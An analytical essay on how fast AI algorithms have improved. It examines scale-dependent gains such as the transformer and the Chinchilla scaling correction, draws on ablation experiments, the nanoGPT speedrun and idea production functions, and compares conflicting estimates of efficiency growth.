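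A failed idea can also spread widely before anyone notices that it is wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from experiments on fairly small models that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and much less on more training text. As a result, several early language models were trained on too little text, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Barnett's catalogue includes the Chinchilla result, which took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, but not the mistaken advice it replaced.

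### Josephson's argument that the best methods need large computers

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable methods have needed large amounts of compute to find and validate. In small experiments for his study with Sanderson and colleagues, combining three methods that help at any scale gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5, whereas he credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. He reasons that laboratories with more compute have a large advantage in finding methods like the transformer, because such methods can look useless or harmful in small tests.

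Josephson suggests that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but doesn't explain how he reached that figure. Multiplying Sanderson and colleagues' lowest estimates for three such methods (20 for the transformer, 4.8 for sparse attention and 7 for mixture of experts) gives a combined gain of 672. Adding this to the gain of 3.5 from the other methods would put the scale-dependent share of the total above 99%. But gains that multiply are easier to compare as doublings, and 672 is about 9.4 doublings while 3.5 is about 1.8, which makes the scale-dependent share 84%. Both calculations treat the gains as independent, which is doubtful.

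The experimental evidence is weaker. In the latest version of the study, Sanderson and colleagues tested two scale-dependent methods, sparse attention and multi-query attention, in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Both methods made training less efficient in the smaller model and left efficiency roughly unchanged in the larger one, so neither experiment reached the scale at which the methods should help. The combined gain from the three methods that supposedly help at any scale also fell, from 3.5 to 1.8.

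Multi-query attention is a particularly poor example for his argument. In the discussion of Josephson's article on LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter pointed out that the method is meant to make a finished model run faster, which the experiments didn't measure. Sanderson and colleagues themselves report that it made text generation twelve times faster in the original 2019 paper. The method was therefore already useful in a small model, and engineers could have predicted much of its value in larger ones by calculating how much memory it would save.

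According to the same reply, researchers first found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments that used around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the compute in recent frontier training runs. The 2017 paper largely confirms this for the transformer. It contradicts Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop, but not his claim that they need it for validation.

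The reply went further and said that the transformer was a huge improvement even at very small scale. Sanderson and colleagues cite research that found an older design, the LSTM, more efficient in small models. They could both be right if they mean different things by "small". The transformer had already set translation records at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but an LSTM might have beaten it if both had used far less compute. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's gain depends on scale.

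The reply added that these three methods are unrepresentative, because large single advances are probably easier to notice and so more likely to turn up early, in small experiments. Small experiments might therefore be a good way to find an occasional advance like the transformer but a poor way to find the many modest improvements that make up the rest of progress. That would be nearly the opposite of Josephson's conclusion.

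### Can small experiments predict large gains?

A small experiment can be enough even when a method's gain changes with scale, provided the change is predictable. A method that does worse than the existing one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, narrows the gap at 10¹⁹ and matches it at 10²⁰ may be worth trying at 10²². Josephson accepts that researchers can often extrapolate, but argues that leading laboratories now do so from experiments that are small only compared with their final runs. A hundred H100s running for a week at a third of their maximum speed would perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 0.05% of the estimate for the largest Llama 3.1 model, but 500 times Barnett's figure for the transformer.

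People in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how well such extrapolation works. One pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments a thousand times smaller. Another doubted that OpenAI had foreseen GPT-4.5's disappointing results. A third had heard rumours that GPT-4.5 predicted text as well as expected but did worse on practical tasks. If so, the forecast was accurate, but for the wrong measure of performance. It is also easier to predict how a chosen design will improve than to decide which of two designs will be better at a size nobody has tried.

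Lourie and colleagues tested that harder task on an old question about the transformer, which is whether to normalise the numbers flowing through the network before or after each layer's main calculation. The original design does it after, and most later models do it before. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on normalising before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with models of 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, but they had to train more than 1,500 of them. They estimate that this used about as much compute as four or five models with a billion parameters. They needed so many because, as a separate test showed, trying 16 combinations of training settings at each size didn't reliably show how performance improved with scale. They needed 256 to measure it accurately.

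They also knew the right answer in advance, and their data did not clearly support it. When they fitted a separate curve to each arrangement and let the curves level off at different points, the fits predicted that the original arrangement would overtake the newer one at sizes they hadn't tested. When they assumed that both would level off at the same point, the newer arrangement stayed ahead. They preferred the newer arrangement partly because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had measured, which are sensible reasons. A small laboratory with a new idea would have to make the same judgement without already knowing the right answer.

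## Experiments that rerun old and new AI methods at several scales

Researchers who study past progress know which designs won, so they can retrain old and new designs side by side and measure how much compute each improvement saved. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, because an influential estimate seemed too large for the known improvements to explain. That estimate came from Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared published language models in 2024 and concluded that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If many separate improvements produced that reduction, undoing them one at a time in a modern model should make it perform much worse.

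### Undoing one improvement at a time

The experiments began with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. The researchers replaced one component with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. They compared models at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. That loss represents about as much uncertainty as choosing the next piece of text from 200 equally likely options.

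| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU function inside each layer instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalising formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05 |

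In the first version of the paper, replacing an LSTM, the older kind of network, with a fully modern transformer gave a 6.28-fold gain at this loss. Three other improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other work: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (in which only a few parts of a large network process each word), 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by 6.28 gives about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

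Multiplying even the small gains in the table together may overstate their combined effect. If the gains multiplied, undoing four of the changes at once would have caused a 3.55-fold loss, but the loss was only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so this kind of test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

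How much the gains overlap depends on how one reads the results. Smooth curves fitted to models of several sizes give a figure of 1.33. Individual training runs give 2.7, according to a footnote in the revised version, which removes most of the discrepancy. With either figure, the four changes explain very little of the 22,000.

### Training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes

The missing factor could come from methods that help more as compute grows, which a test at one small size would not show. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier words. The researchers trained eight sizes of each on web text, with up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They also trained a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, with the four changes undone.

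The gap between LSTMs and modern transformers widened from about 6 at a loss of 5.3 to 26 at a loss of 4.4. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis of the paper, reports the same trend by compute, with a gain of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. In contrast, the retro transformers and the transformers trained with SGD instead of AdamW each stayed almost the same distance behind the modern ones at every size.

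The widening follows from the shapes of the curves. The researchers assumed that no model can get below a loss of 1.9, and that the excess over 1.9 shrinks as a power of compute:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = b × C^(−β)

Here L is loss, and a, b, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The resulting gain, f(C), is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). The gain is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and it grows without limit as C increases if the transformer's exponent, β, is larger. For modern transformers β was 0.094, so ten times the compute removed about a fifth of the excess loss. At large enough scales, small differences between exponents matter more than the gains in the table.

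### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended a way to divide compute between model size and training text, now called Kaplan scaling, which led developers to train models on too little text. The Chinchilla study replaced this recipe in 2022. If the two recipes agree at some compute budget and a developer then gets 10,000 times as much compute, Kaplan scaling increases the model's size about 830-fold and the amount of text only 12-fold, while the Chinchilla recipe increases each 100-fold.

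A mistake in the exponent hardly matters near the sizes where people first measured the exponent, but it wastes steadily more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from the published formulas instead of measuring it. According to Forethought, the two recipes are about equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP. Switching improves efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and by nearly 10 at the scale of the largest models of 2025.

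Later research traced the mistake to using models that were too small, not counting the parameters that represent individual words, and using the same warm-up period for training runs of every length. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that the correction took two years because the error wasted little money until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. If so, researchers found the better recipe soon after it became worth finding. The gain of 10 also assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 advice until 2025, which seems unlikely given how much money they would have wasted.

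### Totals of 6,930, 21,400 and 3,360

The first version of the paper gives a total gain of 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025. The second total is larger, despite covering a shorter period, because it ends later. The gains from the two scale-dependent changes grow with compute, and the compute used for leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. The starting date makes no difference because both totals compare the latest transformers with an LSTM.

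| | To 2023 | To 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-scaled transformer | 725 | 846 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | Nearly 10 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | About 2.5 |
| Total | 6,930 | 21,400 |
| Share from the first two rows | 89% | 91% |

The values in the first row grow slowly because the 2020 training recipe limits the transformer's performance. Some of the advantage a well-trained transformer would have over an LSTM appears in the second row instead.

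The percentages are shares of doublings. A 21,400-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings. The transformer accounts for 9.7 of them (68%) and the Chinchilla correction for 3.3, which brings the total for the two to 91%. Without these two changes, the gain would be about 2.5-fold.

In the revised version, the gain from the LSTM to the Kaplan-scaled transformer is 352 instead of 725. The total gain is 3,360, with a sensitivity range of 485 to 35,860, and the two changes account for 88% of the total. This share is much steadier than the total because halving a gain of 725 removes only one of about thirteen doublings.

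It is harder to say how much of the estimate by Ho and colleagues this explains. The first version describes 6,930 as within a factor of 3.18 of 22,000. But Ho and colleagues also estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. At that rate, a gain of 22,000 times would take nine and a half years, and eleven years would bring a gain of about 93,000 times. Measured over eleven years, the unexplained factor is about 13 for the first version and 28 for the revision. Two changes may still account for most of the progress that these experiments can explain, but the experiments may leave a good deal of progress unexplained.

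### Extending the line to 10²³ FLOP

All the totals depend on extending curves far beyond the models that anyone trained for the study. The two gains that Forethought lists show how much this matters. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, the gain rises from 6 to 28, or 4.67-fold for a hundredfold increase in compute. The gain therefore grows as compute to the power of log(4.67)/log(100), which is about 0.33. From 10¹⁷ to 10²³ there are three more hundredfold steps, so the estimate is

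28 × 4.67³ ≈ 2,800

The exponent of 0.33 is close to the 0.34 implied by Gundlach and colleagues' own calculation that the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year while compute grows 4.2-fold. The size of the gain at a given scale is less certain. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the line through the two points gives about 1,400×. The first version's figures imply about 2,700× there (725 times a Chinchilla factor of 3.7), before counting the smaller changes. The revised figure of 352 implies about 1,300× if the Chinchilla factor is the same. For 10²³ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues claim only in the text that the gain is "more than 100×".

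The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²³ FLOP is 500,000 times larger, while the two points used to draw the line are only a hundredfold apart, so a small error in either point greatly changes the estimate at that scale. The revised version gives the gain at the smallest scale as 7.9 from fitted curves and 5.9 from individual runs. Using 7.9 and leaving the other point at 28 lowers the estimate for 10²³ FLOP to about 1,250. Using 5.9 raises it to about 3,000.

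The line may be too steep. Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the line gives 130. A line from 28 at 10¹⁷ through 50 at 10¹⁹ would reach only about 160 at 10²³. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different baselines and neither trained LSTMs at that scale. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 60, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated 91 for the compute of 2017. The transformer was a large improvement by all these estimates, but there is very little evidence on whether it now saves a factor of 160 or 2,800.

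### How one invention can produce a smooth trend

Even with this uncertainty, the experiments show how an advance can look modest when it is discovered and enormous later. The transformer's estimated gain was 91 in 2017 and much larger by 2023, although the idea had not changed. Byrnes asks readers to imagine that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025. If the transformer's gain grew tenfold with scale in that time, the usual method would put algorithmic progress at about 39% a year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. Forethought reports that the gain of 21,400 would have been only 155 with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

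A single invention could therefore account for most of a decade's measured progress without causing a jump in any one year. Under AI Impacts' method, a gain that grows by 63% a year counts as part of the trend. Someone who saw only the smooth curve might reasonably conclude that hundreds of small ideas produced it.

The same line can be extended downwards, though this is no safer than extending it upwards. A mid-1990s workstation that performed 100 million operations a second could complete about 10¹³ in a day. At that scale, the transformer's advantage on this line is only about 20% to 30%, which a researcher could easily have missed or attributed to better tuning. This fits Sutskever's remark that researchers in the 1990s had computers too small for convincing demonstrations. It would mean that the transformer was unlikely to be discovered early, however simple the idea looks now.

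Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, so its advantage would be hard to miss. Larger computers may therefore make up for poorer judgement about which ideas to pursue. But a large advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the idea and try building it.

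### Choosing a baseline

The gain from the same sequence of modern models grew by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but did not grow when measured against ordinary transformers. This is because the only difference left between the modern models and ordinary transformers is mixture of experts, which the calculation treats as a constant factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues point out that people could keep measuring exponential progress relative to an old method while making none relative to current ones.

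An LSTM is an odd baseline for 2025, since nobody would have trained one with 10²³ FLOP or more. Without the transformer, researchers would probably have improved the LSTM or switched to another design. Fogel allowed for such improvements when he estimated the value of railroads, comparing them with the best canals that people might have built by 1890. The AI experiments instead used a standard LSTM and excluded variants developed after 2018. They therefore measure how much transformers improve on an old design, which is likely more than the world would have lost without them.

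The whole transformer also counts as one change in these experiments. The 2017 design combined several other ideas with attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at particular words. Researchers had already added attention to translation systems in 2014. A historian who counted each idea separately would find the same total gain, but spread across more changes.

Another difficulty is that researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. The team put equal effort into tuning the size of training steps for both designs, but other settings matter too. When they turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the transformer's curve, lowering the loss that much takes more than four times the compute. Since a single setting can matter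 nearly as much as the whole gap measured at small scale, an unknown better setting for large LSTMs could flatten the line considerably. The researchers acknowledge this, and say an exhaustive search at larger sizes would be too expensive.

Some of the choices favoured LSTMs instead. Every model read passages of only 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. A transformer's ability to use much earlier text should help more with long documents, so the experiments may understate its advantage in the tasks people now give it.

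### Mixture of experts

The constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Since the larger estimate comes from the smaller scale, the studies are unlikely to both be right about the size of the gain unless they used very different baselines.

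Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the first version's total for 2023 from 6,930 to about 24,000, close to the 22,000 that the paper set out to explain. Scale-dependent changes would then account for about 98% of the doublings. Replacing 2 with 20 would raise the total to about 69,000, three times too high. The close match with 7 may be a coincidence, because many language models published in those years did not use mixture of experts.

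The two designs may need different amounts of training text to make the best use of the same compute, so a test that gives both the same amount of text can understate the benefit of mixture of experts. According to the revised version of the paper, researchers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts, and these might be scale-dependent, but they fall outside the period studied.

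### Byrnes's analysis and the missing improvements

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about the core of language models. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to network designs, optimizers and the like have probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He first guessed three to five times, then raised the figure after readers pointed out methods he had missed. He relies heavily on the experiments already described, so his agreement is not independent confirmation, and he says he has no experience of training language models.

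His discussion of what the experiments omit is more useful. Early transformers needed so much memory for long passages that processors would have spent most of their time idle, and a series of changes since 2019 made long passages practical. He considers these changes very important but doesn't know how to measure them. He also finds it odd that Gundlach's total nearly matches Ho's. If Gundlach's calculation leaves out several real sources of progress, its total should fall well short of Ho's, so some of the included gains may be overestimated.

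Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. They cite a comparison in which most common web-text datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the creators of one new dataset claimed a tenfold gain. The effect of better data may be larger on practical tasks. For example, a model trained on carefully chosen textbooks might answer more science questions correctly without predicting ordinary web pages any better.

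Byrnes tries to separate these sources using nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He divides this 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the processors and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, and swapping the 5 and the 8 would fit just as well. Testing the split would require training nanochat on GPT-2's data and GPT-2's design on nanochat's data.

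Byrnes's estimate is much lower than those of some people inside AI companies. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of four a year, which Byrnes takes to imply a factor of at least 3,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its processors' capacity, then buy more processors and find that connecting them lowers the figure to 40%. If its engineers restore it to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider who had already counted the extra processors at 60% would count the same improvement twice by adding that gain. Byrnes's explanation is plausible, though Amodei knows about unpublished methods that Byrnes does not.

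Post-training is the hardest part to fit into these totals. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but reasoning models also cost more to run. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind them probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward it for doing so. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts gets almost no examples to learn from. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, so the 91% applies only to predicting text during pre-training.

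### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives almost the opposite picture of progress. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on a machine with eight H100s. By early 2025, 21 successive changes had cut the time from 45 minutes to about three, a factor of 15. They affected nearly every part of the process, including the optimizer, the network design and the precision of the arithmetic. If all 21 had contributed equally, each would have made training about 14% faster.

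The experiments on small transformers gave a very different result, a gain of between 1.3 and 2.7 from four changes together. Much of the difference arises because the speedrun measures minutes rather than operations, so a change that keeps the processors busier helps even if the model needs just as many operations. One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the training software, which Byrnes reports made training 9% faster. He expects such savings to run out, since processors can't be more than 100% busy. The speedrun also includes methods from after 2023 and began with a training program that nobody had tuned for speed.

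The speedrun is good evidence that many small improvements can add up when people compete on a fixed task. It is weaker evidence about large models, because a change enters the record by saving time on a small model. The record also leaves out entrants' failed attempts.

Some gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that a group of optimizers including Muon, which was developed for the speedrun, was about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues avoided this decline with different settings. Forethought describes a similar pattern for data in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that removing low-quality text helps small training runs, but that it is best to remove nothing when there is enough compute.

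A drop from 1.4 to 1.1 removes about 70% of the gain, measured in doublings. If every improvement in the speedrun shrank by the same proportion, the factor of 15 would become about 2.2 in a model twelve times as large. This is only an illustration, because savings from using the processors more efficiently might shrink less. But a laboratory that tested all its ideas on a model the size of the speedrun's could overrate all 21 changes and also underrate a method like the transformer.

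## Forecasting progress from computing power and investment

Forecasters rarely predict individual methods. Most combine all improvements in methods into one trend and multiply it by the trend in hardware. The result is effective compute, which is training compute times algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency equals 1 for a chosen starting method and rises with algorithmic progress. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and methods 20 times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms. It should perform about as well as a model trained with that much compute and 2020 methods.

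*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. It rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10, and efficiency accounts for about 45% of the doublings. Small differences in these rates compound over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives yearly growth of about 5-fold in the compute used for the largest training runs and 2- to 6-fold in efficiency. Over five years at those rates, compute would grow about 3,000-fold, but effective compute, which includes efficiency gains, could grow between 100,000-fold and 24 million-fold.

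Multiplying the trends in computing power and efficiency assumes that a better method gives the same gain at every scale. Extending the trends also assumes that whatever raised efficiency will continue to do so, so some forecasters model the research that produced those gains.

### How research becomes efficiency

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation for how quickly research improves a technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, applies a version that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. With a constant k to set the units, it is

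dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is efficiency, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, and R is research input, which can include researchers and the compute they use for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much doing more research at the same time helps. Doubling research input doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work.

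The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant amount of research keeps efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles, unless research increases.

When research and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research. This ratio is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research and efficiency have both recently tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

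A forecaster can badly misestimate the return without noticing while research input keeps growing. The table shows how efficiency that has been tripling each year would change if research input suddenly stopped growing, assuming λ is 1.

| Return to research | Growth in efficiency over the next three years |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 4.3-fold |
| 5 | 13-fold |
| Any of these, if research keeps growing as before | 27-fold |

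### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The returns of 1/3 and 5 are roughly those for the whole US economy and for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in crop yields and medicine, and for the US economy as a whole it halved about every 13 years.

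Bloom and his co-authors chose cases for which they could measure both progress and the research aimed at it. They also considered combustion engines, the speed of air travel and solar panels, but couldn't find suitable figures for research. This rule favours technologies that people have worked on for decades and measured in the same way throughout, though it doesn't directly select for falling productivity. A new line of research seldom has such records in its first years, when improvements may be easiest. If research productivity fell within each line but researchers kept moving to new ones, productivity across the economy could stay level even though it fell in every case in the study.

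Their figures for the whole economy address this objection, as does their broad sample of US public companies. For each company, they compared research spending with growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies, by an average of around 10% a year.

The companies were not selected for having a famous technology, which makes this a useful check, but the sample has other selection problems. A decline can be measured only for companies that appear in two decades. Companies whose research stopped working may have closed before then, which would make the average decline look too small. On the other hand, many companies join the stock market after an unusually successful product, and their next decade would probably look worse even if research had become no harder. The general decline is well supported, but 10%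 a year is an unreliable estimate for a typical company.

Chips are a famous example of falling research productivity, yet their return to research is high. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years while research grew by nearly 7% a year, so density doubled five times for each doubling of research. A forecaster who expects AI to behave like chips would use the table to predict 13-fold growth, while one who expects it to behave like the whole economy would predict 2.2-fold growth. The return also depends on the unit of measurement. Density quadruples when the width of a transistor halves, so measuring width instead would halve the return for chips.

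### The chance of a jump

Forecasts based on effective compute usually follow smooth curves, so a forecaster who wants to allow for a sudden jump needs a probability for it. Suppose some technologies eventually jump and others never do, and each one in the first group has a 1% chance of jumping in any year until it does. Its chance of jumping within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A forecaster who doesn't know which group a technology belongs to has to multiply 9.6% by the share of technologies that ever jump.

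| Share that ever jump | Chance of a jump within ten years |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8% |
| 24% | 2.3% |
| 32% | 3.1% |

These shares are Sempere's estimate for large, robust jumps, his looser count of big jumps, and AI Impacts' figure for trends that people suggested because they might contain a big jump. The forecast varies fourfold depending on which share is used.

The yearly chance of a jump matters just as much. If it were 5% instead of 1%, even the lowest share would give a ten-year chance of 3.2%. The yearly chance is hard to estimate from history because technologies that jump early are overrepresented among those that have already jumped. A technology that has gone fifty years without a jump is more likely to be in the group that never will. At a yearly chance of 1%, this lowers the 32% share to about 22% and the ten-year chance to 2.1%.

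### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Current estimates of how fast AI's methods are improving differ even more than the estimates of jumps. Anson Ho, who led the study that produced the figure of 22,000, reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He prefers to call this software progress because his estimate includes gains from post-training and better data.

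Other estimates come from Aaron Scher, who looked for models that reached the same capability with less compute, and from Ho's 2025 work with the Epoch Capabilities Index. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using a representative design and a representative collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds an estimate based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on science questions.

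| Estimate | Main evidence | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published language models | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Models with equal capability | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | Not given as a yearly rate |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
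| Prices | Cost of running models | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |

The ranges use different levels of confidence, and the narrowest one mostly reflects repeated runs of the same small experiments.

Comparisons of published models can be misleading because there are so few models to compare. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If compute efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244-million-fold (5¹²) in a year. That rate is implausible, but less obvious accidents of timing can affect the other comparisons too.

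*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a given capability also varies between developers, by a factor of up to 61. If efficiency triples each year, that is equivalent to almost four years of progress, so a trend can look steep or flat depending on whose models are in the data. The same study found that improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Ho's earlier work assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and he accepts that correcting this might make his estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

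In Patel and Han's experiments, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over six years, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The gain from model designs is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found in separate experiments for everything except the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, but the best design and the best data together gave only about 15-fold. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because the improvements in test scores roughly add up. But gains that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute, so a forecaster should use the combined gain of 15-fold.

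Patel and Han's models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and the tests consisted mainly of easy multiple-choice questions. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also point out that much of the work on model design has made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

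Agreement between estimates can mislead as well. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three estimates that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months, two for the cost of training a model and one for the cost of running it. He thinks the fall in running costs is mostly due to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation can also make training seem to need less compute than it does. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance for 3% of the training compute, but only because somebody had already trained the larger model.

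Estimates for pre-training can also miss most of what is improving. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text before post-training. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, these figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but improve greatly after that. A change in how the models split up text may have distorted the comparison. If the figures are right, though, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and reasoning, where researchers have the least public data on compute.

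### If training compute stopped growing

If training compute stopped growing, the historical rate of algorithmic progress would be too high a forecast, because the largest gains depended on scale. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over three years, efficiency would grow about 35-fold at the first rate (2^(36/7)) and about 7-fold at the second (2^(36/13)).

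Both rates come from the first version of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and both depend on the chosen start year. The baseline was a kind of LSTM already available in 2012, and spreading the same gains over the years since then makes both rates much slower. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from a single invention, the transformer. The other changes in the calculation accounted for only about a 2.5-fold gain over eight years.

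| Assumption | Doubling time | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows, counting from 2017 | 7 months | 35-fold |
| Compute grows, counting from 2012 | 11 months | 10-fold |
| Compute fixed, counting from 2017 | 13 months | 7-fold |
| Compute fixed, counting from 2012 | 21 months | 3-fold |
| Compute fixed, no new invention like the transformer | 6 years | 1.4-fold |

The last row is probably too pessimistic about real AI systems because it leaves out better data and post-training. But it shows how much the 7-fold forecast depends on another invention comparable to the transformer arriving when expected. One such invention in eight years is very little evidence of how often they occur.

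The level at which compute stops growing also matters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that doubles every two years for ten years. A small laboratory that never bought larger computers would have seen much slower progress than the published trends imply.

Forethought thinks that scale dependence could either lower or raise a forecast for fixed compute. It could lower the forecast because efficiency at fixed compute improved more slowly in the past than people had thought, and so may also improve more slowly in future. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases.

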